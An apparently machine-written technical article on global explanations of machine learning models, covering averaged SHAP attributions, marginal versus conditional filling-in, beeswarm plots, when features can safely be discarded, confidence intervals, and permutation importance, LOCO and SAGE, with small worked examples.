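# Global explanations of machine learning models: averaged feature attributions, feature-effect plots and concept-based methods

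## What a global explanation is and what it can be about

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes inputs called features, such as the area, floor and surroundings of an apartment, and returns a prediction. The prediction may be a price, a probability, or a score for a class such as "zebra". A person can see how a simple model behaves from its formula. A linear regression, for instance, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A neural network may do millions of multiplications for a single prediction, too many for a person to follow by hand. An explanation of such a model is a summary of its behaviour that a person can understand.

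A local explanation covers one prediction. The chapter *Shapley Values* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning gives the example of a model that predicts a price of €300,000 for one apartment, when its average prediction is €310,000. A local attribution divides the difference of −€10,000 among the features: +€30,000 for the nearby park, +€10,000 for the area of 50 square metres, €0 for being on the second floor and −€50,000 for the ban on cats.

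A global explanation summarises the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, population or class. For the apartment model, it might be a list of features ranked by importance across the city, or a curve of average predicted price against area. According to Molnar's chapter *Methods Overview*, most global methods that treat the model as a black box sample some rows, change them, run the model on the changed rows and aggregate the results. The aggregate is usually an average, so a global explanation can be exactly right about the population but wrong about many of the individuals in it.

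### The model, the data and the world

An explanation can describe the fitted model, the relationship in the data, or causes in the world. The same statement can be true of the model and the data but false of the causes, as in a standard example from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One model, a set of readable rules, included the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the rule arose because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

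The statement "asthma lowers the risk" is true of the model, because the predicted risk drops when the asthma entry changes from no to yes. It is also true of the data, where asthmatic patients died less often. As a causal claim it is false and dangerous, because asthmatic patients who stay at home are at much higher risk. The project's purpose was to decide whom to send home, which is a causal question. The researchers rejected their most accurate models, which were neural networks, because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind they contained. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable additive model to data on 14,199 patients from the same study. The asthma pattern appeared again, but as a separate term that a doctor could see and delete.

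Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the distinction exact by asking what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. Write $X_j$ for the feature, $X_{-j}$ for all the others, $Y$ for the outcome and $f$ for the fitted model. Their main definitions are:

- Functional: $f$ never depends on the feature, so $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for some function $g$ and every possible $x$. Only the model counts here.
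- Statistical: $Y$ is independent of $X_j$, either on its own or given $X_{-j}$. This concerns the data, and no model enters.
- Predictive risk: the lowest error that a given class of models can reach without the feature equals the lowest error with it.
- Causal: setting $X_j$ from outside leaves the distribution of $Y$ unchanged.

A model can use a feature that carries no unique information about the outcome, because another feature may duplicate it. Suppose two columns hold the same temperature, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit, and temperature predicts the outcome. Each column is statistically relevant on its own but irrelevant given the other. The fitted model may use either column or a mixture of both, with the same accuracy. *Methods Overview* calls this the Rashomon effect, where several models predict about equally well but have different interpretations. Concluding that a feature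 carries information about the outcome that nothing else does therefore takes a separate argument, beyond showing that the model uses it. It also requires a model that predicts well on new data. *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) lists bad generalisation among its pitfalls, along with unjustified causal readings.

Inferring causes from data is harder still. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the documentation of the SHAP software, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 subscribers, so they knew every true effect. They trained boosted decision trees to predict who would renew. According to the explanations, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one slightly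 reduces it. A hidden variable, how much the customer needs the product, increases both reports and renewals. The explanations also showed a positive effect for advertising spend, although its true effect is zero. This error arose without a hidden variable, because spend was correlated with two real causes of renewal that were in the data and the training procedure tended to use one feature instead of several. The explanations got the effect of the economy about right because, in this simulation, the economy is independent of everything else, which is true of few real features.

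### SHAP values

Many global explanations start from local attributions, most commonly SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP applies the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members, by treating the features as the members and a prediction as the earnings.

The rule needs to know what each subset of features would earn by itself. Let $x$ be the row to explain and $S$ a subset of its $p$ features. Lundberg and Lee define the value function as the expected prediction for someone who knows only the features in $S$:

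$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

With no features known, $v(\emptyset)$ is the average prediction $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. With all of them known, $v$ is the prediction itself, $f(x)$. Adding feature $i$ to a subset changes the value by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, and the size of that change generally depends on which features are already in $S$. The SHAP value is a weighted average over all the possibilities:

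$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

If we reveal the features one at a time in random order, the weight for $S$ is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$. The SHAP value is therefore the average change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ is revealed.

This also shows why the values add up. In any one order the jumps lead from $v(\emptyset)$ to $f(x)$ without a gap, so their sum is always the same, and so is the sum of their averages:

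$$\sum_{i=1}^{p} \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that only one attribution of this additive form also has two other properties: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every subset as before. The theorem takes $v$ as given, so it doesn't show that SHAP values are the one correct attribution, although people sometimes read it that way.

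A small example in Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, shows how much attributions depend on $v$. The model is $f = x_1 x_2$ and the row is (1, 1), so the prediction is 1. Unknown features are filled in from one fixed reference row instead of being averaged over data. With reference (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so each gets ½. With reference (1, 0), the first feature already has its final value, so the second gets the full 1. Both attributions are correct because they compare the row with different references.

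*Shapley Values* warns against two common misreadings. A positive SHAP value does not mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction, and a SHAP value is not the change in prediction that would follow from retraining the model without the feature. Exact values are also hard to compute with many features, because the formula runs over every subset and 20 features have about a million subsets. Software therefore either samples random feature orders or exploits the structure of particular models, such as trees.

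LIME, an older local method, generates altered versions of one input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. Versions closer to the original get more weight in the fit, and the simple model's coefficients are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual weights are chosen heuristically and do not reproduce the Shapley values, so its attributions need not add up to the prediction.

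### Filling in the features that are left out

Most models cannot run on a row with missing values, so computing $v(S)$ requires replacement values for the features outside $S$. Nearly every method that changes one feature and leaves the rest alone has the same problem. There are two standard sources for the replacement values.

Suppose the known feature is that a person is 2 metres tall, and the program must fill in a weight. It can draw from the marginal distribution, the weights of everybody in the dataset, in which case some of the resulting people will weigh 48 kilograms. Or it can draw from the conditional distribution, the weights of people who are about 2 metres tall, and nearly all of the results will be plausible. Marginal filling-in uses $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, where $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features, and conditional filling-in uses $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.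 In much of the literature, "interventional" means marginal and "observational" means conditional. The two expectations are equal in general only if the features are independent.

Now suppose a model takes height and weight as inputs but predicts sleeve length from height alone. Both features are in standard deviations from the mean, so that $f = \text{height}$. Their correlation is 0.8, and the expected height for a given weight is 0.8 times that weight. The person whose prediction we want to explain is 2 standard deviations above the mean on both features.

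| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $v$(nothing known) | 0 | 0 |
| $v$(height known) | 2 | 2 |
| $v$(weight known) | 0 | 1.6 |
| $v$(both known) | 2 | 2 |
| SHAP value of height | 2 | 1.2 |
| SHAP value of weight | 0 | 0.8 |

Conditional filling-in gives weight 40% of the credit even though the function does not use it, because weight is good evidence about height. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a more extreme example, with two binary features that are always equal, and conclude that conditional filling-in is the wrong choice. They argue that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, however height, weight and anything else are related in the world. Finding the effect of one input therefore requires setting it and leaving the others as they were, which means drawing them without conditioning on it. Lundberg and Lee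 had defined SHAP values with the conditional distribution and used the marginal one as an easier approximation, but on Janzing and colleagues' account the marginal distribution is the right one to use.

Marginal filling-in can produce unrealistic inputs, such as a very tall person who weighs 48 kilograms. The training data contained nobody like that, so the model's output there is extrapolation and may be arbitrary. Two models that agree on every real person and differ only on impossible ones could therefore receive different marginal SHAP values, although their conditional values would be identical. The weakness of conditional filling-in is that if two features are always equal, it gives the same values whichever one the model uses. It is also much harder to compute, because it requires estimating how the unknown features vary given every possible subset of known ones.

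Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values depends on the application. In their loan example, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, then set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, in order of their SHAP values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal order. This result is nearly guaranteed for such a model, because a feature's marginal value measures almost exactly how much the prediction changes when that feature is set to its average, but that change is also what a rejected applicant would want to know. In their genetics example, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a drug response from 40 of them, and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Here the conditional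 ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. Part of that advantage came from the sparsity of the model, because when they fitted a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, the weights themselves divided the credit among those genes.

Chen and colleagues also trained a mortality model without body mass index and then included the index in the explanation. Its marginal values were zero, but its conditional values were not. Those nonzero values would mislead an engineer debugging the model, but they could be important to an auditor who suspects that the model has reconstructed a forbidden feature from permitted ones.

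Marginal filling-in therefore suits questions about the model, and conditional filling-in suits questions about the data, but neither suits questions about causes in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a separate definition for causal questions, which splits a feature's total effect on the prediction into a direct part and a part that runs through other features. This definition requires knowledge of the causal relations among the features, which most datasets don't provide. Readers can't tell from the name "SHAP" alone which version a chart shows. Sarpong and Commey note that the general-purpose estimator uses marginal filling-in by default, while the estimator for trees supports both marginal and approximately conditional filling-in.

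### A running model, and three questions

With real data it is hard to know whether an explanation is right, because the thing it explains is too complicated to check. A very small model avoids this. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be independent features, each equally likely to be −1 or +1, and let

$$f = 2x_1 + x_2 x_3$$

The eight possible rows are equally likely, and the prediction for each is easy to work out. The product is an interaction, so the effect of $x_2$ depends on the value of $x_3$ and vice versa. Because the features are independent, marginal and conditional filling-in give the same numbers, so the choice between them can't explain differences between two methods' results on this function.

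Global explanation methods can answer different questions. Importance methods show which features matter by giving each one a score, such as mean absolute SHAP, the average absolute value of the feature's SHAP values over many rows. Feature-effect methods show how the prediction changes with a feature, and they return a curve. The best known is partial dependence, which plots the average prediction when one feature is set to a chosen value in every row.

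Averaged feature attributions and feature-effect plots are not much help with a network that classifies photographs. Its features are pixels, and a curve of the "zebra" score against the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing. People want to know whether the class depends on a concept, a property they can name, such as "striped", which need not be an input feature. Concept-based methods search for the concept in the activations, the numbers that a layer inside the network produces for each image. One of them, TCAV, computes the share of zebra images whose "zebra" score rises when the activations move slightly in the direction of "striped".

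## Ranking features by averaging local attributions

The simplest way to turn local attributions into a global explanation is to compute them for many rows and average their sizes. With SHAP values the result is mean absolute SHAP. For feature $j$ and rows $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$, the score is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big|\phi_j(x^{(k)})\big|$$

The ranking usually appears as a bar chart with the longest bar at the top. The scores are in the units of the model's output. If area has a score of €12,000 in a model of apartment prices, it moves a prediction up or down by €12,000 on average.

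The SHAP values for the running model, $f = 2x_1 + x_2x_3$, can be calculated by hand. Revealing $x_1$ changes the expected prediction by $2x_1$ whatever the order in which the features are revealed, so its SHAP value is $2x_1$. Revealing $x_2$ changes the expected prediction by $x_2x_3$ if $x_3$ is already known, and by 0 if it isn't, because an unknown $x_3$ is equally likely to be −1 or +1. The two cases are equally likely, so the SHAP value of $x_2$ is $x_2x_3/2$, and by symmetry $x_3$ has the same value. The absolute values are the same in every row, so mean absolute SHAP is 2 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for each of the others.

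*From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2020) popularised this practice. Its algorithm, TreeExplainer, uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact SHAP values quickly enough to explain every row of a large dataset. An earlier version of the paper, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019), estimated that computing accurate values by sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for a dataset of 10,745 visits by kidney patients. With some earlier importance scores for trees, a feature's score could fall when the model came to depend on it more, which cannot happen with SHAP values. Lundberg and colleagues also reported that averaged SHAP values were better at detecting the features on which an outcome truly depends.

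### Rows, background data and output scale

An analyst first chooses the rows to explain, which define the population that the ranking describes. The analyst then chooses the background data, the rows that supply replacement values for the features left out of a subset. The background data determines what each explained row is compared with, and changing it alone can change the ranking.

Suppose the analyst explains only the four rows of the running model in which $x_3 = +1$. With all eight rows as background, the scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are still 2, 0.5 and 0.5. With the same four rows as background, they are 2, 1 and 0, because $x_3$ is constant in that background. The model then behaves like $2x_1 + x_2$, and $x_2$ gets all the credit for the product. Both rankings are correct, but the first compares the four rows with the whole population, while the second compares them with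 each other.

A larger background dataset gives steadier values but takes longer, because the running time of the marginal version of TreeExplainer is proportional to the number of background rows. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 rows. The approximately conditional version needs no background dataset because it uses the training-row counts stored in each branch. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) reports that recent releases use marginal filling-in by default.

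For a classifier, the analyst must also choose an output scale. Many classifiers add up evidence on the scale of log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and then convert the total to a probability $p$. The conversion shrinks differences near 0 and 1. A feature that moves people from log-odds of −1 to +1 moves their probability from 27% to 73%. A feature that moves other people from −8 to −4 has twice the effect in log-odds but moves their probability only from 0.03% to 1.8%. The second feature can therefore rank above the first in log-odds and far below it in probability.

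Probability is the natural scale for questions about how many cases to expect or who crosses a threshold, while log-odds suit questions about relative risk and are closer to what the model computes. If a model adds up its features' contributions in log-odds, each feature's SHAP value on that scale depends only on that feature's own value (with marginal filling-in). On the probability scale, the same feature has a smaller effect on people whose other features already put them close to 0 or 1, so the explanation contains interactions that come from the conversion. A model with several classes has a separate output, and so a separate ranking, for each class. Sarpong and Commey use the class's raw score, before its conversion to a probability, as the output.

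### What each aggregate hides

Mean absolute SHAP combines the size of a feature's effect with the number of rows that have it, so a feature with a large effect on only a few rows can rank low. Lundberg and colleagues showed this with a model of the risk of death over twenty years, using 79 features and data on 14,407 people in the United States, 4,785 of whom died during the follow-up. Several medical measurements ranked low but had very large SHAP values for a few people. One of them was high blood protein, according to *Seeing the forest for the trees* (2020), an article from the Allen School, the computer science department where much of the team worked.

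An invented example shows how an average can conceal such an effect. Suppose an abnormal blood test raises the logarithm of the risk by 2 for one person in a hundred, which multiplies that person's risk by about 7.4, and makes no difference for anyone else. SHAP values measure distance from the average, so this feature gets +1.98 for that person and −0.02 for each of the other 99. A second feature raises the logarithm of the risk by 0.1 for half the people and lowers it by 0.1 for the other half, which changes their risk by about 10%.

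| Aggregate of the SHAP values | Common small effect | Rare large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Mean square | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.10 | 1.98 |
| Signed mean | 0 | 0 |

The harmless feature is more than twice as important as the dangerous one when ranked by mean absolute value. The mean square, the most common alternative, reverses the order because it gives large values more weight, but its units are harder to interpret. The maximum shows the rare effect clearly but not how many people have it. It also depends on a single row, so one mistyped measurement can put a feature at the top, and it tends to grow as the analyst explains more rows.

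The signed mean is zero for both features, as it is for all three features of the running model. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average background prediction, so if the explained rows are also the background, the signed means of all the features add up to zero. If the features are independent or the filling-in is conditional, each feature's signed mean is zero for any model. With correlated features and marginal filling-in, individual signed means can differ from zero, but their total is still zero. A signed mean over the whole population is therefore useless as a measure of importance.

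Signed mean attributions are useful for explaining a group's predictions. If the background is the whole population, the signed means within a group add up to the difference between the group's average prediction and the population's. In the running model, the rows with $x_2 = x_3$ have an average prediction of 1, compared with 0 overall, and the signed means are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. An analyst can use the same calculation to ask why a model predicts higher risk in one hospital than in another.

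Averaging within groups still hides differences inside each group, and the result depends on how the analyst defines the groups. In the mortality model, a systolic blood pressure of 180 added more to the predicted risk of younger people than of older ones. Separate averages for people under and over 50 would show some of this difference, but separate averages for men and women might not. Very small groups also give noisy averages.

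Attributions can also be grouped by date. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on a year of hospital records to predict how long procedures would last, then simulated its use over the next three years. They attributed the model's error, rather than its prediction, to its features and plotted the attributions in order of time. Partway through, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not noticeable in the overall error, but the attributions for the room 6 feature changed clearly when it began.

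### Reading a beeswarm plot

A beeswarm plot, which the SHAP software calls a summary plot, shows the individual SHAP values that a bar chart averages. Each feature has a horizontal strip, and each explained row contributes one dot to every strip. The dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value. Dots with similar values pile up, so the strip is thicker where there are more rows. The dot's colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low in that row, usually red for high and blue for low.

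In the mortality model, the strip for sex has blue dots for men on the right and red dots for women on the left, so being male raised the predicted risk. The strips for many medical tests have a thick cluster near zero and a long thin tail to the right. The cluster is the majority of people, who had ordinary results, and the tail is the few whose results changed the prediction a lot. These tails always pointed towards higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues took this to mean that there are many ways to die abnormally early but few ways to live abnormally long.

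In the running model's strip for $x_1$, all the blue dots are at −2 and all the red dots at +2, because a higher value always raises the prediction. The strip for $x_2$ has clusters at −0.5 and +0.5, each an equal mixture of red and blue, because a high $x_2$ raises the prediction when $x_3$ is high and lowers it when $x_3$ is low. Mixed colours far from zero suggest an interaction, with the direction of the feature's effect depending on another feature. A curved effect can also mix the colours, for example when both very low and very high blood pressure raise the risk and middling values lower it. The plot doesn't show which other feature is involved in an interaction, and with thousands of dots the last ones drawn can cover the rest.

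### Dropping features with a near-zero score

People often use the ranking to decide which features to discard. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) found that this is not safe, even when a feature's SHAP value is exactly zero on every row that can occur. They define a feature as safe to discard over a set of inputs if any two inputs in the set that agree on all the other features have the same prediction.

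Their counterexample has two features, with all the data on a ring. They used a linear program to choose the function's values so that the first feature's marginal SHAP values are zero everywhere on the ring, even though the prediction changes with that feature. This is possible because calculating marginal SHAP values involves running the model on points off the ring, where there are no data, and the predictions there can cancel the feature's effect on the ring.

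A smaller version with four rows can be checked by hand. Suppose the only rows are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally common, and the model's prediction on each is $x_1$, giving 1, −1, 0 and 0. The model also has outputs for combinations that never occur. Let the model output 0 at the centre (0, 0) and $-3x_1$ at the four corners, such as (1, 1).

Now take the row (1, 0), and start from the average prediction of 0:

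- If $x_1$ comes first, the program fills in $x_2$ from all four rows. Half the time $x_2$ is 0 and the prediction is 1, and half the time $x_2$ is ±1 and the prediction is −3. The expected prediction falls to −1.
- If $x_2$ comes first, the expected prediction stays at 0, because the positive and negative values of $x_1$ cancel. Revealing $x_1$ then raises it to 1.

The SHAP value of $x_1$ is the average of −1 and +1, which is 0. The same cancellation happens at (−1, 0), and in the other two rows $x_1$ changes nothing in either order, so its mean absolute SHAP value is 0. Since the values must add up to the prediction, the whole attribution goes to $x_2$, whose mean absolute SHAP value is 0.5. An analyst who trusted this ranking would discard $x_1$, the only feature that determines the predictions on real data.

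The solution that Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose is to look at SHAP values off the data as well. Let $\mu^*$ be the distribution in which every feature varies as it does in the data but independently of the others. Its support, which they call the extended support, contains all nine points of the example: the four rows, the centre and the corners. Their Theorem 6 states that

$$\phi_i(x) = 0 \;\text{ for all } x \in \mathrm{supp}(\mu^*) \iff f \text{ does not depend on feature } i \text{ on } \mathrm{supp}(\mu^*)$$

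The real rows all lie in the extended support, so a feature that passes this test can go.

In their proof, Bhattacharjee and colleagues write the SHAP value as a difference, $\phi_i = A_i f - B_i f$, where $A_i f$ averages the value function over subsets that include feature $i$ and $B_i f$ averages it over subsets that don't. $B_i f$ never depends on feature $i$. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, $A_i f$ equals $B_i f$, so it doesn't depend on feature $i$ either. The hard part is showing that $f$ itself then doesn't depend on the feature, which requires the operator $A_i$ to be invertible. They prove invertibility with Lie algebra, by finding a basis in which $A_i$ is triangular with positive diagonal entries. The argument fails on the ring alone, because $A_i f$ there depends on values of $f$ off the ring.

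In practice the remedy takes one extra step:

1. Shuffle each column of the data separately, so that every feature keeps its values but loses its connection to the others.
2. Compute SHAP values for the shuffled rows, with the shuffled data as background.
3. Average the absolute values as usual.

In the four-row example, both features now score 0.5, so the analyst would keep $x_1$. But the whole score of $x_1$ comes from the corners, where its SHAP value is ±2. Its SHAP value is still zero on the real rows. The drawback of shuffling is that the score also depends on the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. A feature that the model uses only on such inputs would get a positive score, and the analyst would keep it although no real prediction depends on it. The shuffled score is useful as a test before dropping a feature, but it describes poorly what drives predictions in the population.

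Real scores are rarely exactly zero. For a model with $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if the shuffled score is at most $\varepsilon$, some function that doesn't use the feature has a mean squared difference from $f$ of less than $d^2\varepsilon$. This guarantee is weak because a constant prediction of ½ has a mean squared difference of at most 0.25 from any such model, so the bound is informative only when $d^2\varepsilon$ is below 0.25. With 10 features the score must be below 0.0025, and with 79 features, as in the mortality data, below 0.00004. The bound also averages over shuffled rows, so the error can be larger on kinds of rows that are common in the data but rare after shuffling. A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular sampling method, with an extra term for its sampling error.

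Ordinary training doesn't particularly favor the exact cancellation in the ring, though nothing in the data prevents it. Someone who wants to hide a model's use of a feature has a reason to produce it deliberately, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that earlier researchers used the same weakness to make an unfair model look fair. They also say that better methods exist for choosing which features to remove, and offer the shuffle for people who will use SHAP anyway.

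### Correlated features and one-hot columns

A feature can also have a short bar because it shares its credit with others. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) lists symmetry among the four defining properties of the Shapley value. Symmetry means that two features that add the same amount to every subset get equal values. For example, a temperature $t$ that is equally likely to be −1 or +1 might be recorded in two identical columns. If a model averages the columns and adds $0.7u$, where $u$ is an unrelated feature that is also ±1, each temperature column scores 0.5 and $u$ scores 0.7. So $u$ ranks first, although temperature has the larger effect. With twenty copies of the temperature column, each would score 0.05, and an analyst who discarded all twenty for their low scores would remove the most important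 information in the model.

If the model uses only one of two copies, conditional SHAP still splits the credit, as it did with height and weight, but marginal SHAP doesn't. Marginal scores can also be too large. A model that computes $3c_1 - 2c_2$ from two identical columns predicts $t$ on every real row, but their marginal scores are 3 and 2. Lundberg and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in a simulation where the outcome depended only on age and body mass index. When the true relationship was curved, a linear model put weight on irrelevant features, whose effects partly cancelled each other.

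Adding the SHAP values of related columns within each row, before taking the absolute value, solves both problems in these examples. The temperature columns then have a joint score of 1 in every case. The order of the two operations matters, and the same point applies to categorical features. Most software represents a category such as the city by one-hot columns, a separate 0/1 column for each city. Suppose that three cities are equally common and that a linear model adds 3 to the prediction in the first, 0 in the second and −3 in the third:

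| City of the row | SHAP, column 1 | SHAP, column 2 | SHAP, column 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | −1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Mean absolute value | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 2 |

A chart with separate columns shows two bars of 1.33 and none for the second city, so another feature with a score of 1.5 would rank above both. Adding the bars gives 2.67, which is too high because it doesn't account for the cancellation in the second row. Summing within each row first gives the correct score of 2.

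This calculation is still flawed because marginal filling-in replaces the columns one at a time, which creates apartments in two cities or in none. The alternative is to treat all the columns as one player in the game and replace them together. The two approaches agree for the linear model but not in general. For the function $x_1x_2x_3$, each feature gets a third of the product, so $x_2$ and $x_3$ together get two thirds. Treated as one player, they get half. A chart with grouped features should therefore be labelled with the method used.

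### Sampling error and confidence intervals

If the model is fixed and the SHAP values are exact, mean absolute SHAP is an ordinary average over a sample of $n$ rows, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the absolute values divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Detecting rare effects requires a large sample. For example, the blood test matters for one person in a hundred, so a random sample of 200 rows has a 13% chance of including nobody affected. In that case, neither the average nor the beeswarm plot can show the effect.

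The background sample adds error, even with TreeExplainer. Methods that sample subsets or orders of features also add noise to each SHAP value, and taking the absolute value turns this noise into a bias. Suppose a feature's true SHAP value is 0 in every row, but the estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors would cancel in a signed mean but not in the mean absolute value, which would be about 0.08 if the errors were normally distributed. More computation for each row reduces this bias, but explaining more rows doesn't. The order of features near the bottom of a ranking may therefore be due entirely to noise.

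A more ambitious interval would cover a feature's importance in the true relationship between the features and the outcome, which the fitted model only estimates. Whitehouse and colleagues developed such intervals for the mean absolute and mean squared SHAP. If the fitted model is put directly into the usual formula, its errors bias the score by more than the interval allows for, so their method corrects for errors in both the fitted model and the estimated SHAP values. The theory also requires a smooth function, but the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero. They therefore replace $|\phi|$ with $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$, which is smooth at zero and approaches the absolute value as $\beta$ grows, and increase $\beta$ with the sample size at a controlled rate.

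These intervals use marginal filling-in and assume that rows with values mixed from two people cover the same combinations as real rows. That assumption generally does not hold if some combinations cannot occur, so the intervals cannot be relied on for data like the ring. The usual calculation also fails for a feature with no effect, because the estimated variance shrinks to zero. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it wider than necessary.

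For conditional filling-in, Gnasso constructed intervals for a different score, a form of SAGE. SAGE measures how much each feature contributes to accuracy, and this form measures accuracy in reproducing the model's own predictions. In 100 simulated datasets of 500 rows, with five independent features and a linear model, the 95% intervals contained the true score 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature. With only 100 datasets, that range is compatible with the intended 95%. However, independent features are the easy case, because the main difficulty in conditional filling-in is estimating how the features depend on each other.

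## Ranking features by how much the model's accuracy needs them

SHAP values measure how much each feature moves the prediction, and computing them doesn't involve the true outcomes. A feature can therefore have a high mean absolute SHAP value without making the predictions more accurate. Suppose the outcome is really $Y = 2x_1$, and the running model, $f = 2x_1 + x_2x_3$, learned the product term from a coincidence in a small training sample. The SHAP values are the same as before, so $x_2$ and $x_3$ still score 0.5 each, but the product term raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1.

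Someone deciding which measurements are worth paying for needs importance for accuracy rather than importance for the output, which shows what drives the model's decisions, good or bad. Measuring importance for accuracy requires rows with known outcomes and a loss, which scores how wrong a prediction is (squared error, for example). The methods below all compare the average loss with and without a feature's information, and differ mainly in how they remove it.

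### Shuffling, retraining and SAGE

Permutation importance takes the information away by shuffling a column. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, but it works for any model:

1. Compute the model's average loss on rows that played no part in its training.
2. Shuffle the values of feature $j$ among the rows, leaving the other columns and the outcomes in place.
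3. Run the same model on the shuffled rows and compute the average loss again.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second. Repeat with several shuffles and average the results.

With $\tilde X_j$ for the shuffled feature and $L$ for the loss, the score estimates

$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

Fresh rows matter because a coincidence the model has memorised looks like useful information on the training rows. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prove that training rows can be good enough if the class of possible models is simple and the dataset is large. They also divide the loss after shuffling by the loss before, instead of subtracting, and call the ratio model reliance. A ratio of 1 means shuffling makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles the loss.

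A more direct approach is to delete the column, train a new model $f_{-j}$ on what remains, and compare:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

Leave one covariate out (LOCO) takes one extra round of training per feature, and its score compares two models, one trained with the feature and one without it. Fisher and colleagues call this measure algorithm reliance because the two models share only the training algorithm.

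SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced, removes features in every possible combination. Let $f_S(x_S)$ be the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The value of a subset is the loss that it saves compared with always predicting the average:

$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_\varnothing)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_S(X_S))\big]$$

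A feature's SAGE value is its Shapley share of this total. Covert and colleagues define $f_S$ with conditional filling-in but compute it with marginal filling-in.

In the running model with $Y = f$ and squared error, the scores are:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Leaving out and retraining | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| SAGE | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

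Shuffling $x_1$ leaves half the rows unchanged and gives the rest the opposite value. Predictions for the changed rows are wrong by 4, so their squared error is 16 and the average over all rows is 8. Without $x_1$, the best available prediction is $x_2x_3$, which is wrong by 2 in every row, for a squared error of 4. Permutation importance is twice as large because shuffling gives the model false information about $x_1$ instead of just removing it. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that this factor of two holds for any perfect model under squared error. If the features are independent, permutation importance is then twice the total index, which is the average variance left in the outcome when every other feature is known.

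Permutation importance puts $x_1$ ahead of $x_2$ by 4 to 1, and SAGE by 8 to 1. The product $x_2x_3$ accounts for 1 of the outcome's variance of 5, and the model needs both features to predict any of that part. Shuffling and retraining therefore both count the product's full contribution twice, once for $x_2$ and once for $x_3$, while SAGE splits it between them, so only the SAGE values add up to the variance. Mean absolute SHAP also gives 4 to 1, but the match with permutation importance is a coincidence, because mean absolute SHAP isn't in squared units. If the coefficient of $x_1$ were 4 instead of 2, mean absolute SHAP would give 8 to 1 and permutation importance 16 to 1.

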